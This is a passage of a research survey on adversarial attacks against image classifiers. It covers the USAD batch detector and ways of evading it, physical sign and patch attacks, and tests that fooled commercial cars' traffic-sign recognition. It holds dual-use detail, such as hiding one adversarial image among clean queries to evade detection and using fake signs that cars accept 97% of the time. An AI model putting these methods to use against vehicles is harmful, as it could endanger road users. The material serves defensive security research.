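Zhou and colleagues first attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at an ε of 4/255, and filled each query batch entirely with successful adversarial images. The attacker did not know about the test. They also compared USAD with MMD-DUAL, which combines MMD tests with different kernels. These are the detection rates at a 5% false alarm level:

| Test | 10 queries | 20 queries | 50 queries |
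|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29.2% | 48.6% | 83.2% |
| MMD-DUAL | 75.2% | 97.8% | 100% |
| PCD alone | 48.6% | 82.8% | 100% |
| VD alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% |

VD accounts for the entire result here. SAMMD's detection rate also varies between experiments, so little can be concluded from small differences between tests. It detected 83.2% of batches of 50 in this experiment and 56.2% in another with apparently the same attack, network and ε.

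An ε of 1/255 is harder. With 50 queries, all adversarial, SAMMD and USAD had these detection rates, where ViT is a vision transformer, a newer type of network:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: SAMMD / USAD | ImageNet, ResNet-50: SAMMD / USAD | ImageNet, ViT: SAMMD / USAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 19.0% / 81.0% | 5.1% / 13.5% | 73.2% / 100% |
| BIM | 14.8% / 21.9% | 10.2% / 19.6% | 75.8% / 100% |
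| PGD | 19.2% / 66.3% | 9.0% / 21.7% | 54.5% / 100% |
| C&W | 14.7% / 52.8% | 5.5% / 64.0% | 47.2% / 100% |
| AutoAttack | 16.0% / 29.8% | 10.7% / 74.8% | 69.1% / 100% |

USAD outperforms the other methods in every comparison, but on the two ResNets it misses many batches, including about four in five of those attacked with BIM. Zhou and colleagues measured how much four attacks changed the spread of the features on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack changed it least, and VD alone detected that attack only 26.1% of the time. FGSM changed it most, and VD detected it 79.4% of the time.

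### Attackers who know about USAD

In the main test with an informed attacker, Zhou and colleagues changed PGD so that it raised the classifier's loss while lowering the detector's statistic. At 4/255 with 10 queries, this cut VD's detection rate from 100% to 18.6% and PCD's from 48.6% to 38.8%. USAD was harder to evade because the attacker had to keep both statistics low. It still detected 81.8% of batches with 10 queries and 99.8% with 20.

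In an appendix experiment, Zhou and colleagues adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack to evade USAD, which then detected 44.8% of batches, even with 50 queries in each. This result is less favourable than their description of USAD as robust to informed attackers. The adapted attack ran for 200 steps per image, compared with five for their standard iterative attacks. The average L2 change was 0.072, about a twelfth of the largest change that the PGD limit allowed, so evasion did not require a visible change.

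USAD did better than a recent detector that judges images one at a time, which caught none of the images made to evade it in the same way. But the attack used fixed weights for its competing goals, whereas Carlini and Wagner's original method searches for a good weight, so a more careful attacker might lower USAD's 44.8% further.

### Alarms without an attack

The test can flag a batch that differs from the reference set for reasons other than an attack. Zhou and colleagues tested batches of clean images from CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same ten classes. PCD flagged 7.8% of the batches and VD flagged 9.8%, compared with the intended 5%.

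Raising the threshold fixed this with little loss of detection. With the threshold set so that only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches raised alarms, PCD still detected 99.57% of PGD batches at 4/255 and VD detected 99.93%. However, these attacks are easy for USAD to detect, and CIFAR-10.1 differs only mildly from CIFAR-10. A new camera or a different group of users could change the features more, and the defender would need examples of such changes to set the threshold.

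Related queries could also cause false alarms. USAD uses the ordinary permutation test, which assumes that images are independent, although Gao and colleagues had warned that this assumption can fail. If one customer uploads 50 photographs of the same dog, their features will probably vary much less than those of 50 random pictures, and VD may treat the batch as an attack.

### A few adversarial images among many

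An alarm applies to the whole batch and does not identify which images are adversarial. Zhou and colleagues suggest ranking the images by how much each contributes to the statistics, or passing the batch to a detector that judges each image separately. The 5% guarantee does not cover those decisions about individual images.

Mixing in clean images also makes attacks harder to detect. With batches of 50 images at 4/255, USAD detected 90.0% of the batches that were 40% adversarial and 35.0% of those that were 20% adversarial. VD alone detected 99.8% and 77.8%, so adding PCD made detection worse in this case.

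Larger batches help only up to a point. Zhou and colleagues tested smaller shares of adversarial images at 8/255, with a reference set of 100:

| Adversarial share | USAD, 50 queries | USAD, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 11.1% |

According to their analysis, halving the adversarial share requires about four times as much data for the same detection rate. The amount of data is measured as nm/(n + m), where n is the size of the reference set and m the number of queries. With n = 100, going from 50 to 1,000 queries raises it only from 33 to 91, and it stays below 100 however many queries are added. To find rare attacks, a defender therefore needs a larger reference set as well as more queries.

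When one image in a batch of 50 was adversarial, USAD flagged the batch at most 5% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate allowed for clean batches. An attacker who needs only one image to succeed can therefore send it among 49 ordinary ones without designing it to evade the test.

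## Physical attacks since 2016 and their detection

An attacker alters a physical object once and cannot control how it is photographed afterward. A car approaching a road sign may photograph it dozens of times, each from a different distance and angle. Kurakin's prints, by contrast, had to fool a network only in photographs taken from close up and nearly straight ahead.

In another early attack that was about as limited, Sharif and colleagues (2016) printed adversarial patterns on eyeglass frames, which made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* that the pose, distance and lighting hardly varied in that experiment.

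### The objection from moving vehicles

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that such attacks would fail against a moving car. A camera has a fixed resolution, so fine detail visible up close disappears from farther away. Even if a pattern fooled the network at one distance, the car would read the sign correctly at others, and a majority vote over the video frames would give the right answer.

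They attacked YOLO, an object detector. An object detector is a network that finds and labels the objects in a scene, and has nothing to do with detecting attacks. They altered pictures of stop signs with FGSM, Kurakin's iterative method and the attack of Szegedy and colleagues. The changes were large, with an ε of 51 out of 255 for FGSM. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances, which gave these destruction rates:

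| Attack on YOLO | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative | 32% | 86% |
| Szegedy's attack | 51% | 93% |

The figures for 1.5 m rest on few images, because YOLO detected only 28% of the unaltered signs at that distance. Against a separate network that only classified signs, the FGSM attack survived better at the greater distance, with its destruction rate falling from 70% at 0.5 m to 22% at 1.5 m. Lu and his colleagues attributed this to a coarser pattern that shows up better from afar.

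They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. It once called one a sports ball, but only for two frames.

None of these attacks took distance or angle into account, so the experiment could not show that one that did would fail. Lu and colleagues recognised this and asked whether anyone could make a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions.

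### Optimising over many viewpoints

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that it was possible. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for an altered image x′ that maximises

E[ log p(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ], over random transformations t

Here t might rotate or rescale the image or change its brightness, and d is the distance between the altered and original images after both are transformed. The constant λ sets how heavily the search penalises visible changes. At each step, the attacker samples several transformations and follows the average gradient. A pattern that works from only one position scores badly on average, so the search moves away from it.

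"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes an attack on Inception v3, the network from Kurakin's experiment. The attack altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures to make the network give each one a randomly chosen wrong label. Under random simulated transformations, the network gave the chosen label 96.4% of the time and the correct one 0.9% of the time.

The same method works on solid objects if t includes rendering a three-dimensional model from a random viewpoint. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern meant to make the network classify it as a rifle, and a baseball with one meant to make it classify the ball as an espresso. They photographed each object 100 times from many viewpoints. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photographs and as a turtle in 2%. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59% and as a baseball in 10%. It correctly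 classified prints without the pattern every time.

A pattern that has to work under a wider range of conditions generally needs a larger change to the object, which is one reason why later physical attacks are often easy to see.

### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt and his colleagues altered real road signs to fool classifiers. They optimised the alterations over photographs of a sign taken under different conditions as well as over simulated variations, because simulation can miss physical effects. They confined the alterations to areas shaped like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs, and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

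They attacked two networks, one trained on US signs and one on German signs with US stop signs added. The aim was to make each network read a stop sign as a particular speed limit. They photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed it from a car that approached at up to 20 miles per hour. The table shows how often the network read the chosen speed limit:

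| Alteration | Network | Still photographs | Video from the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-like stickers | US signs | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The researchers had cropped every picture around the sign by hand before the network classified it, so these results do not settle whether the attack works on moving vehicles. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the videos from that experiment (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones.

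Lu and colleagues argued that cropping a sign closely and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and angle. An object detector must draw its own box around the sign and never places it exactly, so the pattern shifts within the box. The criticism was fair, but imprecise boxes cannot fully explain why detectors resisted the stickers. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped the pictures at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the stickers still caused a wrong label 90% of the time on one network and 100% on the other.

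Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) produced a counterexample to their own sceptical position. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* describes physical objects that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, although the changes had to be large.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, made a newer version of YOLO miss stop signs from up to 30 feet away. With a poster over the sign, the network missed it in 85.6% of video frames in a laboratory and 72.5% outdoors. With stickers, it missed the sign in 85% of laboratory frames and 63.5% of outdoor frames. The poster also worked on Faster R-CNN, a network it was not made for, in 85.9% of laboratory frames but only 40.2% of outdoor frames. Eykholt and colleagues left tests on moving vehicles to later work.

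*Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) nested one pattern inside another so that the attack would work at different distances. The centre fools the network from close up, and the whole pattern fools it from far away. The paper reports high success rates from 6 to 25 metres away.

By the end of 2018, several groups had found patterns that worked over a range of distances. Lu's original objection still applied to some extent to attacks on a complete car, which nobody in these studies had tested.

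### Patches in everyday photographs

An attacker can also add a patch to the scene instead of altering the objects already in it. A patch is a printed pattern, usually bright and conspicuous, that makes a network recognize something that isn't there. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) leaves the scene unchanged and puts a dotted sticker on the camera instead.

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, tested patches under less controlled conditions. They used expectation over transformation to create 60 patches, each meant to make one of three object detectors report an object such as an apple or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers used their phones to take 1,011 pictures of the printed patches in public places. The patch usually filled about 2% of the picture.

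When the researchers pasted the patches into image files, the patches made their target object detectors report the intended object 23% to 50% of the time. In the photographs, this fell to between 3% and 17%. Causing a false report of any object was easier. Across all the patches, the three detectors reported some object at the patch in 17% to 38% of the photographs. Patches that filled more of the picture generally worked better.

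These rates are far below those for the turtle and the stop signs. The patches appeared small in the photographs, and the volunteers chose the distance, angle and lighting. An attack that works in most of its designers' photographs may therefore do much worse in photographs taken by other people.

### Tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, made the first large measurement of these attacks on commercial systems. They drove four car models from 2023 and 2024 past altered signs and checked whether each car's display showed the sign. They did not know which networks the cars used, so they designed the attacks against two public object detectors and relied on the attacks also working on the cars.

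The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign, including one by Eykholt's team, and applied them to stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. The five pairings of car and sign, three attacks and two source networks gave 30 combinations. The researchers tested each one three times, driving at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in sunshine. The cars recognised the unaltered signs on every run.

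The attack succeeded on all three runs in two of the 30 combinations and failed on all three in the other 28. Both successes were against stop-sign recognition in the car that could read both kinds of sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

A low average success rate does not protect the owner of the one vulnerable car. Eykholt's attack, which had transferred between academic networks only 18.9% of the time, was one of those that fooled this car in all three runs. But three runs are few, and an attack that works half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of succeeding in all of them.

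Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems generous, because they added up the sales of five brands but tested cars from only four, and they assumed that one car model represents everything its brand sells.

The researchers also found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it is hidden. They showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there until they had passed the spot.

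Hiding a sign is harder if the car remembers signs it has already detected, because the attack has to work in every video frame. If frames were independent, an attack that hides a sign in 90% of frames would succeed in all 20 frames of an approach only 12% of the time. A fake sign has to be detected only once, so one that is detected in 10% of frames would succeed in 88% of such approaches. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the true gap is probably smaller. Still, averaging over frames, as earlier papers usually did, can overstate the success of hiding attacks and understate that of fake signs. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

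Memory cannot explain most of the attacks' failures on the cars, though, because the only car they fooled had memory and they never fooled the one car without it. The attacks' poor transfer to unknown networks probably matters more.

### Fake signs and edge patches

A later test on commercial cars used fake signs and succeeded much more often. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented DiffSign, a method that uses an image generator to draw pictures that a car recognizes as a particular sign but that look to people like a logo or street art. They drove cars from two leading brands past the pictures on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each arrangement. The cars' displays showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign 97% of the time.

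The contrast with 6.67% could arise because cars store detected signs in memory, or because the two studies used different attacks. In separate tests on recorded video, the fake stop sign worked in 85.4% of cases on sunny days and 47.8% at night.

Ma and colleagues also showed pictures to 121 people. Only 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. But only 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life, so many people might still find it odd.

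In *The Outline of Deception* (December 2025), Ji, Hu and colleagues hid an attack by altering only a narrow ring around the edge of a sign and matching its colour and texture to the surroundings. They left the number or symbol in the middle untouched. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. The attack succeeded 78.3% of the time on the network it was made for and between 43.3% and 51.7% of the time on three others. The success rate fell as the distance increased.

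The researchers cropped the photographs before classifying them, as Eykholt's team had done in 2017, and used no vehicle. The study therefore shows that an inconspicuous change can still mislead a classifier after being printed and photographed, but not whether it would mislead a car's vision system.

### Uncertainty detectors on patches and signs

Feinman and colleagues tested changes to image files, most of them spread thinly over many pixels. A patch is large, bright and confined to one place, which might make it easier to detect. Few published studies seem to have tested whether uncertainty can be used to detect physical attacks, and *APRICOT* contains the most direct test.

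Braunegg and colleagues adapted both of Feinman's signals to Faster R-CNN. They estimated density in the last feature layer before classification, using ordinary photographs as the reference. For uncertainty, they applied dropout to the same layer at a rate of 0.5 and measured the variance of the predicted classes. They could not apply dropout earlier in the network, because each pass would then have produced different boxes.

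The network reported 4,428 objects in the test photographs. Patches caused 273 of those reports, and the task was to identify them. Braunegg and colleagues plot ROC curves and describe density, uncertainty and their combination as effective, but they give no ROC-AUC or detection rate in their discussion. The combination was only slightly better than uncertainty alone.

The researchers suggest that uncertainty worked well because many patches caused the network to predict a wrong object other than the intended one, which would put those predictions near a class boundary. This fits what is known about dropout variance, which responds most strongly there. The explanation also limits the result, because the designers made the patches for other networks and had not tried to keep uncertainty low. A patch optimised against this particular network might produce a more confident mistake. The researchers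 also warn that ordinary errors by the object detector complicate the scores, since dropout may flag those too.

Recognising a patch by its appearance may be simpler than measuring uncertainty. Braunegg and colleagues trained an object detector to find patches, using ordinary pictures with artificial patches pasted in. It reached an average precision of 0.94 out of 1 on the photographs. Training on patches of random noise worked almost as well, so the network had probably learned to look for colourful, highly textured shapes. An attacker could respond by making patches with more natural colours, like Ji's edge patches.

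Other studies report that uncertainty rises under physical attacks or similar conditions. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) studied a patch on the road that can steer a car out of its lane within a second. Uncertainty, estimated from 20 dropout passes, was relatively large as the car approached the patch. The system used this uncertainty to plan a safer path instead of raising an alarm, which avoids the problem of what to do after rejecting an input.

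*Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) studies networks that label every pixel in a scene and finds higher entropy in the attacked regions. Its simplest detector sets a threshold on the image's average entropy. *Detection of Uncertainty in Exceedance of Threshold (DUET)* (2023) uses a Bayesian network to locate patches and estimate the uncertainty of each location. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) found that dropout uncertainty rose on false points injected into laser-scanner data if the network had trained only on clean data.

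None of this shows that a detector would catch a well-made sign attack. The confidence scores that Eykholt's team published for its stickers give some reason for doubt, because the same kind of sticker can produce much more confident mistakes in one network than in another. On the network for US signs, the wrong label had an average confidence of only 0.62, so a threshold on confidence might have caught many of the photographs. The stickers fooled the network for German signs in 12 of 15 photographs, and in 8 of those its confidence exceeded 0.9.

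In video, a detector can also compare the network's outputs from one frame to the next. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) proposes looking for inconsistencies between frames, and finds that tracking objects across frames makes attacks harder but doesn't stop them. A pattern optimised to work from every distance would presumably produce fewer inconsistencies.

### An untested inference about photographs

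Two earlier results suggest that model uncertainty might detect adversarial examples better in photographs than in image files. In Kurakin's experiment, photographing the images undid most of the confident iterative attacks. On CIFAR-10, Feinman's dropout-based uncertainty signal missed images that the basic iterative method (BIM) had pushed well past the class boundary. If the attacks that are hard to detect are also the ones that photographing undoes, the camera would remove many of the attacks that the uncertainty signal misses.

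This is an inference from separate experiments on different networks, not a published finding. Searches turned up no study that ran a dropout detector on photographs of BIM images. The closest test is in *APRICOT*, but it used patches designed to remain adversarial when photographed.

There are also reasons to doubt the inference. In Lu's test at 0.5 metres, photographing undid 32% of the iterative attacks and 78% of the FGSM attacks, whereas in Kurakin's experiment it undid more of the iterative ones. Lu's test used much larger changes and targeted an object detector, so the two results need not conflict, but iterative attacks are evidently not always fragile. On CIFAR-10, Feinman's combined detector performed worst against FGSM, the attack that best survived photographing in Kurakin's experiment. An attacker who optimises for the photograph, as Athalye's and Eykholt's teams did, can also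 produce confident errors that persist when photographed.

A direct test would need photographs of printed clean images as the harmless class. Printing and photographing made Inception v3 less accurate even on clean images, so they might also raise its uncertainty. A detector that compared photographed attacks with clean image files could therefore detect the effects of printing and photographing instead of the attack.
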